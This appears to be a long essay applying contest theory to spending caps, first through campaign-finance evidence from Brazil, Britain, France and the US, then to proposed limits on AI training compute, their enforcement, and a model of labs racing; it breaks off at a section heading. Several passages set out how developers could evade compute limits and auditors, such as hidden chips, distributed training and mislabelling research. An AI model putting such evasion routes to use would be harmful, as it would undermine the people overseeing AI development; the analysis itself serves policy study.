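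Capping the total lets contestants choose the most efficient mix of inputs. It works best when the inputs have a common unit and the regulator can inspect the accounts. Sports leagues can count dollars or pounds, but the naval powers could not agree how many small cruisers equalled a large one. Even a cap on money can miss unpaid help, such as the volunteers in Che and Gale's lobbying example. A contestant can also disguise one kind of payment as another, as Saracens showed, so the rule needs a broad definition of spending.

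If a regulator can watch only one input, it should look for one that the others depend on. A limit on training compute, for example, would achieve less if better algorithms could easily replace compute. A cap also gives contestants a reason to invest in improving substitutes, so a limit that works well at first may weaken over time. Tightening it in response could make matters worse, as the example with substitutes shows.

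Capping the result is attractive when the result does the harm. A limit on a car's top speed, for example, applies equally to a team with a better engine and one with a better body. But a regulator may be unable to measure the result until it is too late, and capping results makes little sense when society wants them, as with a vaccine. Such a cap can also backfire between unequal rivals if the highest effort always wins, as Che and Gale found.

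Disclosure may help with inputs that a cap doesn't reach. In *Dynamic Multi-Activity Contests*, Arbatskaya and Mialon (2012) find that contestants spend less overall if they see one another's long-term investments before choosing their short-term efforts. The Washington treaty required similar disclosure for capital ships and aircraft carriers. Each country had to tell the others when it started a replacement ship and how large it would be. The treaty could have extended that duty to cruisers without a yardstick for comparing them.

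## Checking limits against election campaigns

Election campaigns offer the best test of spending limits outside the laboratory, because the limits vary between places and over time and candidates usually have to report their spending. Alexander Fouirnaies reports in *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?* (2020) that more than half of the world's democracies limit what candidates may spend. Studies so far have found little evidence that limits raise total spending. The best evidence on this point comes from Brazil, where a tighter limit left total spending unchanged or slightly lower, attracted more candidates and made mayors less likely to be reelected.

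Campaign money involves two contests. Candidates compete for votes, and a spending limit caps their effort directly. Donors compete for favours from politicians, and a contribution limit caps what each can give. Che and Gale wrote about donors, but researchers can rarely observe which donors want the same favour or what it is worth to them. A candidate who faces only a contribution limit can also keep spending as much as before by finding more donors. Limits on candidates' spending are therefore the better test of what a cap does.

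### A tighter limit in Brazil

In 2015, after a corruption scandal, Brazil's Supreme Court banned company donations and Congress limited what candidates for mayor could spend. The limit was R$100,000 (about $30,000) or 70% of the most that any candidate in the same town had spent in 2012, whichever was higher.

The adjustment for inflation then created something close to an experiment. It raised the flat limit by 8%, to cover about a year of inflation, but raised the 70% limits by 34%, because those were based on spending in 2012. Candidates could now spend R$108,039 in towns where the top spender in 2012 had spent slightly less than R$142,857, and about R$133,700 in towns where the top spender had spent slightly more. Nobody could have known in 2012 that this threshold would matter, so towns just below it should resemble towns just above it.

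Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2017), in *Money and Politics*, compared the two groups after the 2016 elections. Of the 18 town characteristics they checked, only population differed at the line, so they adjusted for it. The table shows their estimates for towns at the line.

| Average per town | Limit of R$133,700 | Limit of R$108,039 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest spending by one candidate | R$95,036 | R$84,824 |
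| Average spending per candidate | R$64,177 | R$58,472 |
| Total spending | R$176,336 | R$169,001 |
| Number of candidates | 2.93 | 3.19 |
| Eligible mayors who won re-election | 34% | 23% |

The tighter limit clearly restrained the biggest spenders, but the 4% difference in total spending could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 12.5% to a rise of about 4%, so a small rise is possible but a large one is unlikely.

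In the online appendix to the published article, Avis and colleagues estimate the effect on total spending in twelve other ways. Total spending is lower under the tighter limit in eleven estimates and about R$1,500 higher in the twelfth, a difference far too small to mean anything. Six of the eleven decreases are statistically significant at the 10% level, but three of those six come from simple comparisons of averages, which probably exaggerate the effect because towns above the line had spent more in the past.

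The tighter limit also narrowed the gap between strong and weak candidates. Sitting mayors spent about R$10,300 less under it, while their challengers' combined spending hardly changed. The mayors' share of the vote was 6.6 percentage points lower. Candidates were also less wealthy, which fits the fact that about three quarters of the extra money raised under the looser limit was the candidates' own.

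Some of the mayors' losses came from facing more rivals. Avis and colleagues used their data to simulate other limits and found that cutting a limit from R$100,000 to R$50,000 would reduce the average mayor's vote share by 6 points. If no new candidates could enter, it would fall by only 3 points.

### Why the total barely moved

Under the tighter limit, each candidate spent about 9% less on average, but there were about 9% more candidates, so total spending barely changed. Something similar can happen in Che and Gale's model, where a cap can make it worthwhile for a third contestant to join.

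Avis and colleagues explain their results with a lottery contest in which candidates differ in how much support they gain from each unit of spending and how hard they find it to raise money. They point out that a cap can raise total spending in this model. Fang found that a cap cannot do so in a lottery contest, but assumed that everyone's spending is equally effective.

For example, suppose winning is worth 100 to both a mayor and a challenger. Each unit of the mayor's spending gains as much support as four units of the challenger's. Raising a unit of money costs the mayor 1 and the challenger 2. Their formulas then imply the following:

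- Without a limit, the mayor spends 9.9 and the challenger 4.9, for a total of 14.8. The mayor wins 89% of the time.
- With a limit of 8, both spend 8, for a total of 16. The mayor wins 80% of the time.

The challenger's spending rises by more than the mayor's falls because the challenger needs several units to match one of the mayor's. Measured in units of the mayor's spending, the total support gained from spending still falls from 11.1 to 10. The limit would therefore suit a regulator who wanted less campaigning, but not one who wanted candidates to spend less money.

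Spending could also have risen in some Brazilian towns even if it fell on average. In Che and Gale's all-pay auction, the tighter limit would cut total spending by 19% wherever two candidates were already spending the full amount. But the total could rise in a town where the weaker candidate often stayed out under the looser limit. A study of more than a thousand towns measures the net effect of these changes, and Matějka and colleagues similarly expected a law to work on balance across many contests.

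Few towns seem to have fitted Che and Gale's model closely, however. In that model, both contestants spend exactly the limit when the cap is tight. In the Brazilian towns with the tighter limit, the highest spender used only 79% of it on average, although some candidates spent exactly the limit. A lottery contest probably describes these elections better.

Every town in the comparison had a limit, so the study shows the effect of tightening a limit by about a fifth. It can't show how spending changed when Brazil first introduced limits. A simple comparison of 2012 with 2016 wouldn't isolate the effect of introducing them either, because the ban on company donations took effect at the same time everywhere.

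### Britain, France and North America

Britain has limited candidates' spending since 1883. Fouirnaies collected data on more than 70,000 candidates who ran for the House of Commons between 1885 and 2019, including each candidate's spending and spending limit. Parliament sometimes changed the formula for the limits in ways that affected only some constituencies, and he used those reforms to separate the effect of the limits from national trends.

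Fouirnaies found that higher limits made campaigns more expensive, mainly because of advertising. Higher limits also reduced the number of candidates and increased incumbent MPs' advantage in both money and votes. If Che and Gale's effect were common in British elections, raising a limit should often have made campaigns cheaper. With fewer candidates, total spending in a constituency may have risen by a smaller percentage than the cost of a typical campaign did.

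The long-run trend points the same way. An article published by CEPR, a network of economists, reports that British candidates together spent the equivalent of up to 20,000 average adult incomes on a general election in the 19th century, compared with about 500 in recent years. It names spending limits as one of the main reasons for the fall. But incomes have grown a lot since then, so spending itself has fallen by much less than these figures suggest. Candidates spent an average of 75% of the limit between 1885 and 1911 but only about a third of it in recent years. Most now spend well below the limit, so it probably isn't what holds their spending down.

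From 1990, candidates in French local elections faced a spending limit if their district had more than 9,000 inhabitants. From 1995, the state also repaid candidates in those districts for money they had put into their own campaigns, up to half of the limit, if they won more than 5% of the vote. In *Spending Limits, Public Funding, and Election Outcomes*, Broberg, Pons and Tricaud (2022) compared districts just above and just below 9,000 inhabitants. From 1995, differences between the two groups could reflect the limit, the repayments or both.

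In elections to departmental councils (a level of government between towns and regions), the limit and the repayments together reduced an incumbent's chance of re-election by 14.5 percentage points but didn't change the number of candidates. Broberg and colleagues found no effect in the 1992 and 1994 elections, when the limit applied without the repayments. They conclude that incumbents lost ground because of the money for challengers rather than the limit.

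The 1995 law also cut the limits to 70% of their earlier level, so the 1992 and 1994 elections were held under looser limits. Still, Broberg and colleagues found similar effects where candidates were least likely to reach the limit, which supports their conclusion. They have full spending records only for districts above the line, so their comparison can't show whether the limit changed total spending or the spending gap between candidates.

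Avis and colleagues also cite a 2008 study of Canadian federal elections by Kevin Milligan and Marie Rekkas, which links higher limits to more spending by incumbents, fewer candidates and lower turnout. Harvey (2020) studied the United States, where the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Buckley v. Valeo* struck down limits on campaign spending in 26 states. Afterward, more Republicans and fewer Democrats ran for state office, and Republicans won a larger share of the vote. Harvey's main results concern who ran and who won, so they don't show whether total spending rose.

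Tighter spending limits hurt incumbents in Britain and Brazil but protected them in Otsubo's laboratory experiment. Otsubo's challengers had to outspend the incumbent to win, so a limit held them back. Brazilian mayors could raise money more easily than their challengers, and a limit made this advantage less useful.

### Limits on what donors give

Che and Gale offered some evidence from the United States. The Federal Election Campaign Act of the 1970s limited campaign contributions, including a limit of $5,000 per election for a political action committee, a group that collects money for campaigns. Spending on congressional races then doubled. Che and Gale call this consistent with their prediction but "not definitive", because other things changed over the same years and donors could contribute indirectly.

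They were right to be cautious. The figures they cite show real spending doubling between 1976 and 1992, but the contribution limits were already in force by 1976, so the figures don't show how spending changed when the limits began. Without a similar group of races that had no limits, nobody can tell whether spending would otherwise have grown even faster.

The size of the increase is also hard to explain by a cap alone. In Che and Gale's model with two lobbyists, a cap can raise total spending but never quite double it. Something else must have contributed, such as a rise in the value of political favours. After *Buckley*, candidates were also free to spend whatever they could raise.

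Che and Gale also pointed to findings by several researchers that close races attract more contributions, so a cap that made races closer might increase spending. The Brazilian limit did make races more competitive, but total spending did not clearly rise. This is reason to doubt that closer races alone are enough to increase spending, at least when the same limit also stops the strongest candidates from spending more.

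Studies of donor limits in other countries have mostly looked at different outcomes. Saad Gulzar, Miguel Rueda and Nelson Ruiz studied limits on individual contributions in Colombia. Broberg and colleagues report that the Colombian study found that looser limits led to more public contracts for the winning candidate's donors. This suggests that donors get something valuable for their contributions and that a limit can reduce it. The finding doesn't show how limits affected total spending, the gap between candidates, the number who ran or the success of incumbents.

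*Interest Groups' Contributions and Political Selection* (Peveri, 2021) found that Brazil's ban on company donations had little effect on political competition overall, but reduced the electoral advantage of some incumbents, including those with little education. The contrast with Avis and colleagues' results suggests that limits on donation sources and limits on candidates' spending can have quite different effects, even in the same elections.

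Donors also may not compete in the way Che and Gale assume. In *Informational Lobbying and Competition for Access*, Cotton (2007) cites Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues, who argue that total contributions are much smaller than they would be if money bought policy directly. Business groups in an earlier survey said they gave mainly for a chance to talk to politicians. If that is right, a donor who gives less than a rival may still get a meeting, and the contest is less like an all-pay auction for a single prize.

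### Money that the limits miss

American donors who had reached the contribution limits could give "soft money" to the national parties until Congress banned it in 2002. Since 2010, outside groups called super PACs have been able to raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, as long as they don't coordinate their spending with a candidate.

This makes it hard to judge American limits from candidates' accounts. If a limit pushes money from candidates to outside groups, the accounts will show a fall even if total spending stays the same. The doubling that Che and Gale cite could also understate the true increase if soft money was growing at the same time.

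Brazil's rules left fewer gaps. The country had no political action committees, and party spending on a candidate's behalf counted towards the candidate's limit. Candidates had to report every transaction within 72 hours. According to Avis and colleagues, those who exceeded the limit risked a fine of five to ten times the excess and an eight-year ban from running for office. A ban that long makes the limit close to a rigid cap, because few politicians would accept it in exchange for one victory.

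Avis and colleagues still checked whether campaigns were getting round the limit. Parties estimated the value of donations in kind themselves, so they could set it too low. If a restaurant hosted a fund-raising event, for example, the party might record only part of what it was worth. But neither reported donations in kind nor the parties' own spending rose under the tighter limit.

They also checked whether candidates turned to social media, but the evidence that Facebook posts replaced money is weak. In the 2017 draft, candidates under the tighter limit were 6 percentage points more likely to have a Facebook page, and they posted more often. In the appendix to the published article, the difference is only 1.6 points and could easily be due to chance.

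These checks can't detect spending that left no record, such as cash used to buy votes. Candidates close to the limit have the strongest reason to hide spending, so some of the fall among the biggest spenders may not be real. If the tighter limit led candidates to hide enough money, total spending could have risen even though reported spending fell. The researchers assume in their simulations that no one spends outside the official accounts, so the simulations don't address this possibility.

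There is better evidence that the limits helped candidates who had resources other than money. In *Special Interest Trade-offs*, Cammett, Novaes and Tuñón found that stricter spending limits on mayoral campaigns improved the electoral results of Republicanos, one of Brazil's main evangelical parties. They argue that religious organisations have a local presence and can mobilise voters cheaply. A spending limit doesn't reduce that kind of effort, and makes it more valuable relative to advertising.

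### Which lessons apply to other contests

The effect on the leader probably applies to many kinds of contest. In Brazil, a limit on campaign spending hurt mayors who were good at raising money and helped a party backed by strong churches. In any contest, a regulator can consider what each contestant does best and expect a limit to help those whose strengths it doesn't restrict, without knowing how much anyone values the prize.

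A tighter spending limit attracts new entrants only where entry is easy. Running for mayor of a small Brazilian town takes a party's nomination and a modest budget, so a tighter limit could quickly attract another candidate. If the number of candidates had stayed the same and each had still spent 9% less, total spending would have fallen by about 9% rather than 4%. In an industry where a newcomer needs years of preparation and billions of dollars, a limit is unlikely to attract entrants, at least in the short run, so it might reduce total spending by more than the Brazilian figures suggest.

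Elections provide much weaker evidence about contests in which a small lead decides the outcome. Avis and colleagues estimate that a 1% increase in spending raises a challenger's share of the vote by 0.74% and an incumbent's by 0.64%, so extra money improves a candidate's position gradually. In a race for a patent, or for a contract that goes to the best measured performance, a slightly better result may win the whole prize. The election studies don't rule out Che and Gale's effect in those contests.

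Enforcement may be the hardest part of campaign spending limits to copy. An electoral court can inspect every candidate's bank account, count all spending in one currency and remove a winner from politics. Companies in different countries don't answer to a single authority, and much of their effort may not appear in any public account, so an equally strict formal limit could restrain them much less.

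Changing who wins also doesn't guarantee a better result for everyone else. The stricter limits gave voters more choice and less wealthy candidates, but Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2022) report no significant short-run improvement in education or health.

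## Limiting training compute

Training compute is the computation used to create an AI model. Developers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Current proposals would limit the size of each training run, the share of a company's compute that goes to research, or the supply of chips that can train models. No government has tried any of these limits, so this section applies contest theory to AI without testing whether it fits. If it does, a strict limit would probably not raise total spending on training, but it could make the race closer. Better algorithms would also erode the limit's effect within a few years unless the limit slowed research too.

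### Runs, shares and chips

The compute thresholds already in law trigger extra duties but don't limit training. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must meet requirements such as testing for severe risks and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 imposes duties at 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that accepts these duties can use as much compute as it likes, so the thresholds are closer to a small entry fee than to a cap.

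A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction, contains an actual ceiling. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose three levels:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only approved methods.
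- Below 10²², anyone could train a model freely.

The treaty would also limit further training of models that predate it to 10²³ FLOP. A technical body could exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The ceiling is deliberately low, and 50 to 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting how a company divides its compute. In its example, capabilities research (work that makes models more powerful) falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Capabilities research includes training, experiments on algorithms, and the company's use of its own models for research.

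The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published tentative rules for American companies. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, offer four options:

1. A temporary pause, during which companies might have to spend all their compute on running existing models.
2. A requirement to spend, for example, at least 70% of compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results the company publishes. That leaves at most 5% for everything else.
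3. A delay on automated research, so that companies could use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would replace the second option.
4. A limit on risk itself, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by independent assessors.

More than two dozen researchers proposed the "hardwired pause" in October 2026. For about ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain the proposal in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Three of the researchers add in Mint that the older chips would go out of use once enough of the new ones were available.

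### Whether these limits could backfire

A cap is more likely to backfire if it is rigid, makes unequal rivals more evenly matched, or attracts new entrants. It is also more likely to backfire if luck matters little or costs rise steeply. The table gives a best answer for each condition.

| Question | Ceiling on each run | Limit on research share | Halt to training chips | Known or guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
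| Can a company exceed it at a price? | No, if inspectors catch violations | Yes, by buying more chips | No, once the old chips are gone | The rules are known, their enforcement is a guess |
| Does it make developers more equal? | Yes | Not at first | Probably not | Inferred from the rules |
| Would newcomers catch up? | Probably many | Few | Very few | Guess, though the cost of a run is roughly known |
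| Does luck decide who wins? | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Guess |
| Does each gain in speed cost more than the last? | Probably | Probably | Probably | The direction is plausible, the size is a guess |

The limit on the share of compute used for research is the easiest to get round. Dean and Larsen would begin with disclosures under SB 53, whose maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would matter little to a company that spends billions. They want to move to a system with real liability as soon as possible. But even a company that obeys the rule can do more research by buying more chips. With a 20% limit, it must buy five chips to add one to research, but it can use the other four to serve paying customers. If those four pay for themselves, the limit adds nothing to the cost of research.

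The limit also loosens in absolute terms as companies grow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that compute doubles every six months. At that rate, 20% of a company's compute would exceed the original 66% after about ten months. The company would still do less research than it would have without the limit.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Fithian says that China as a whole has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Both claims bear on how unequal the developers are, but the theory depends on how much each developer values winning and what its effort costs, and outsiders can only guess at those.

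The form of the limit also affects how evenly matched the developers are. A ceiling in FLOP applies equally to everyone, so it reduces the advantage of having the most chips, while a percentage limit preserves that advantage. In the all-pay auction with valuations of 100 and 50, a common cap of 20 raises total effort from 37.5 to 40. If a percentage rule instead caps the stronger contestant at 40 and the weaker one at 20, the stronger one can win by going just above 20. The weaker one therefore usually stays out, and total effort falls to 18. While companies' chip stocks are fixed, a percentage limit is thus less likely than an equal ceiling to raise total effort.

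An equal cap on training compute could bring many developers level with the leaders. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest legal run would take about 560,000 hours on one Nvidia H100, a chip that researchers use as a standard unit, running at half its maximum speed. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that run would cost $1.1 million, which a university could afford. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which is at least 290 million chip-hours, or some 500 times what the cap would allow.

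If a hundred developers each made one such run, together they would use about a fifth of the chip-hours Astra used, so newcomers alone would not push total training spending above today's level. But the ceiling applies to each run, not each developer. A company with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours, and more than 1,500 such runs in a year. The inspectors could refuse permission, but the draft treaty's article on training doesn't limit the number of runs.

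The hardwired pause has the opposite problem, because newcomers could hardly compete if no new training chips were on sale. The researchers warn in Mint that today's leading developers could become monopolists unless regulators stopped them.

It is unclear how much luck decides the race. If customers spread their business across several similar models, a slightly better model wins slightly more of it, as in a lottery contest, and a cap would not raise total effort. If the first company to automate its research gains a permanent lead, the race is closer to an all-pay auction. An article on verification in War on the Rocks treats both a temporary lead and a durable, decisive one as possible.

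Research probably has diminishing returns, so each increase in speed takes more spending than the last. Gan assumes that a developer must quadruple its research compute to double its pace. With diminishing returns, a cap can reduce spending and still speed up research. Suppose each rival's pace in the 100/50 all-pay auction is the square root of its spending. A cap of 15 then cuts total spending from 37.5 to 30 but raises the rivals' combined pace from 7.1 to 7.7, because steady, moderate spending produces more progress than occasional large sums.

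The average pace still falls from 5.2 to 3.9 for whichever rival is faster. In this example, the cap slows the frontier and speeds up the developers behind it. This helps if the danger comes mainly from the most advanced model, but it may not if the danger comes from having many developers close together.

### Better algorithms

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A fixed ceiling therefore allows more effective compute each year, where effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since the ceiling began. After two years, the ceiling allows 9 times as much effective compute if efficiency grows 3× a year, and 36 times as much if it grows 6× a year.

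| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 9× | 27× | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 6× | 36× | 216× | 2.6 years |
| 60× | 60× | 3,600× | 216,000× | 1.1 years |

The last column matters because the draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A 16-H100 cluster costs about $500,000 and can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week at full speed. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, then in about four years the cluster's owner could use a week of unmonitored training to produce a model that would take the full 10²⁴ FLOP today.

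Regulators could lower the ceiling every year to keep up. At 3× a year, it would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years, and at 6× to about 2.8 × 10²². Inspectors would then have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps home computers.

Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI models more capable. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They also worry about sudden jumps, and cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and points out that limits on human researchers would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research.

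Research on efficiency also needs compute, because developers test new methods by training models, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. A limit on compute could therefore slow the efficiency gains that would weaken the limit, in which case the figures above are too pessimistic.

The size of this effect depends on whether the limit covers experiments. A ceiling on single runs still allows many small experiments, so it needs a separate rule on research. A limit on research share already covers experiments. The next table applies Gan's square-root assumption to efficiency research and shows the total efficiency gain after two years.

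| Share of compute for capabilities research | If the usual gain is 3× a year | If the usual gain is 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 9× | 36× |
| 20% | 3.4× | 7.2× |
| 5% | 1.8× | 2.7× |

So a strict enough limit on research prevents most of the erosion. But the square-root returns are an assumption rather than an estimate. If progress were limited by good ideas rather than experiments, cutting compute would slow efficiency gains by less than the table shows.

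### Longer running times and copying

A developer can also improve a model's performance after training it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can reach frontier-level performance if they use more compute when they run, for example by reasoning for longer or making many attempts at a problem.

None of the limits on training would prevent this, and some would make it cheaper. The second option from Lifland and colleagues moves most of a company's compute to running models, and the hardwired pause would fill data centres with chips designed for running them. If extra running time is a close substitute for training, a stricter training limit may achieve little, as with the substitutes considered earlier. But it isn't a perfect substitute, because a weak model may fail at a problem no matter how long it runs. Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of running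 time might need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

The other route is copying, such as by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This is usually much cheaper than matching the stronger model from scratch. Lifland and colleagues expect limits on American companies to slow Chinese companies too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal.

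In Gan's model, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's advances. That figure comes from assumptions about how far behind the follower is and how quickly it could catch up, so it isn't a measurement. If the true share is close to that, a limit that binds the leader also slows the follower considerably.

Copying would still weaken a ceiling on new training, because many models above the MIRI ceiling already exist. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) are already public. A developer could use such a model to generate large amounts of training data, then train a new model on it with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. Whether that complies depends on whether the compute used to generate the data counts towards the ceiling.

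In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn that ambiguities in how to count compute create loopholes. They want accounting standards that are hard to game but do not discourage companies from spending compute on reducing risk. A rule that counted safety testing towards the ceiling, for instance, would give developers a reason to do less testing.

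### Finding hidden training

A cap on training compute is only as strict as its enforcement. Enforcement is easier because compute is measurable, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, and because a small number of companies own most of it. The supply of new chips is even more concentrated. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips and that only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. A secret factory could not produce frontier chips today. Chips already sold are harder to find, especially if smugglers moved them or a military owns them.

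*Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of that work, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a forbidden training run needs more than about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent. Active concealment might raise that number.

Better algorithms could bring a frontier run below that size fairly soon. If Astra took 100,000 chips and each was only as fast as an H100, a run of the same quality would need 10,000 after about two years of 3× annual efficiency gains, or 15 months of 6× annual gains. Astra's chips were probably faster, which would lengthen these periods to about 2.9 years and 1.8 years if each chip was worth 2.5 H100s. A ten-year pause would therefore need efficiency gains to slow down a lot, and its proponents acknowledge in Mint that its length depends on those gains. They also point out that a cheat who wanted to go well beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips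 for months or years.

A developer might also try to evade a compute limit by spreading a training run across many small sites. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way, across continents and over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, but the progress makes limits on communication speed between chips less useful.

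Inspectors could check a ceiling largely by finding and counting chips, but to check a limit on the share of compute used for research, they would need to know what each chip is doing. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, a company would log and classify every job and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. They consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company could, for example, use compute that isn't in its records or label capabilities research as something else. They argue that additional measures could keep the auditors' error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

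If that error is a share of the company's total compute, it matters more when the limit is stricter. With a limit of 20%, a company could report 20% and use 26%. It would then have 30% more research compute than the rule allows, which under Gan's assumption would make research 14% faster. With a limit of 5%, it could use 11%, more than double its allowance, and research would be 48% faster. A regulator could set the limit lower to compensate for cheating, but honest companies would then do less research than intended.

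Human inspectors could watch for violations that don't appear in the records. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, where they could read messages, code and compute records but not change them. This could help enforce detailed rules without requiring new hardware. One such rule could be a ban on AI systems doing research on their own.

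The drawback is that inspectors would see valuable secrets. The War on the Rocks article compares this to the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They couldn't agree, so the treaty they signed left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. Neither number came from a technical calculation of how many inspections were enough. Governments would likewise have to decide how much cheating they could tolerate and how much access they would give a rival to prevent it.

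Governments would also need time to respond once they found a violation. If research stops but companies keep adding chips, a country that secretly restarts can move faster than it could have at the beginning. In Gan's example, a follower would need 12 months to catch up with a paused leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later. The draft treaty would have this problem because it allows AI chip production to continue as long as the chips go to monitored sites. The hardwired pause would reduce the problem by stopping the supply of new training chips, provided governments could find the old ones.

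## Choosing whom the limit binds

A limit on AI development could bind one developer that volunteers, every developer in one country, or every developer in the world. A narrow limit is easier to introduce, but it leaves other developers free to take the lead. In Gan's 2026 economic model, restraint by one lab achieves only about a quarter of what the same restraint by all three labs would. Other models from that year suggest that two rivals who can watch each other might slow down without any rule if the danger is great enough.

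### How a lab chooses its speed

In a paper dated November 2026, Gan models N equal labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses once what share of its compute to put into capability research. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers.

A lab that puts more compute into research finishes sooner, but it reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge. Going slowly keeps dangerous models in use for longer. In Gan's main version, the benefit of extra safety knowledge outweighs this added risk, so delay reduces the danger. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all the labs.

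If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth B and one lab also wins a commercial prize worth Π. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize instead of that rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much winning depends on arriving early. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

Suppose all the labs are moving at the same speed, and one considers taking an extra month. Let V be the amount by which the danger would fall if every lab took that month. (A V of 1% means that everyone's chance of survival would rise by about a hundredth of its current level.) The lab compares the following:

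1. Its own delay removes only its share of the danger, which is V/N.
2. Everything it hopes to earn arrives a month later, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate.
3. Its chance of winning falls by κ(N − 1)/N². Multiplying this by the prize and dividing by everything the lab expects to have, Π/N + B, gives a proportional loss of κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value, or Π/(Π + NB).

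The lab stops slowing down when the gain no longer exceeds the two losses, so V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the condition for a racing lab:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, all the labs take the extra month together, so nobody's odds change, and all of the danger removed counts. The condition is therefore V = r.

Gan assumes three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, and a prize that makes up half of the industry's value. A racing lab then accepts another month only if V is at least 8.3%. The fear of losing the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that threshold. Under a common rule, the threshold is 0.25%.

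### What a common rule achieves

| | Compute for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, but speed no longer affects the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule almost stops capability research, but the takeoff still finishes in under six years because Gan assumes that each lab's compute doubles every six months. The rule maximises the labs' joint value. Gan leaves out the benefits to customers and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so a government might choose a different speed.

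The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions. Gan takes both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and then picks the κ at which racing labs devote half of their compute to research. The model can therefore show what a common rule might change if labs raced this fast, but not whether they would.

The benefit of a rule shrinks if racing is less dangerous. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a fall of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If that chance is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed speed, because they would go faster even without a prize. Gan notes that in surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10%, but argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

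The calibration also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. If κ stays at 0.075 and the full-speed takeoff lasts 12 months, the labs still race, putting 95% of their compute into research, the most the model allows.

The most important assumption is probably that safety knowledge grows with time. If it didn't, delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous models, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. If knowledge grew at three quarters of the assumed rate, racing labs would again use 95% of their compute for research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 89%. At half the rate, Gan's search found no equilibrium in which all the labs choose the same speed.

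The share of the gap that the prize accounts for depends on the order of the changes. Making the prize independent of speed first removes 63 of the 69 percentage points, or about 91% (third row of the first table). If each lab first had to count all the danger its own research creates, the prize would account for only 39%. Averaging the two orders gives 65%, or 44% when the full-speed risk is 25%.

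Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace on their own if each published its discoveries immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up every lab and endanger them all. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also help foreign rivals.

### When only some labs slow down

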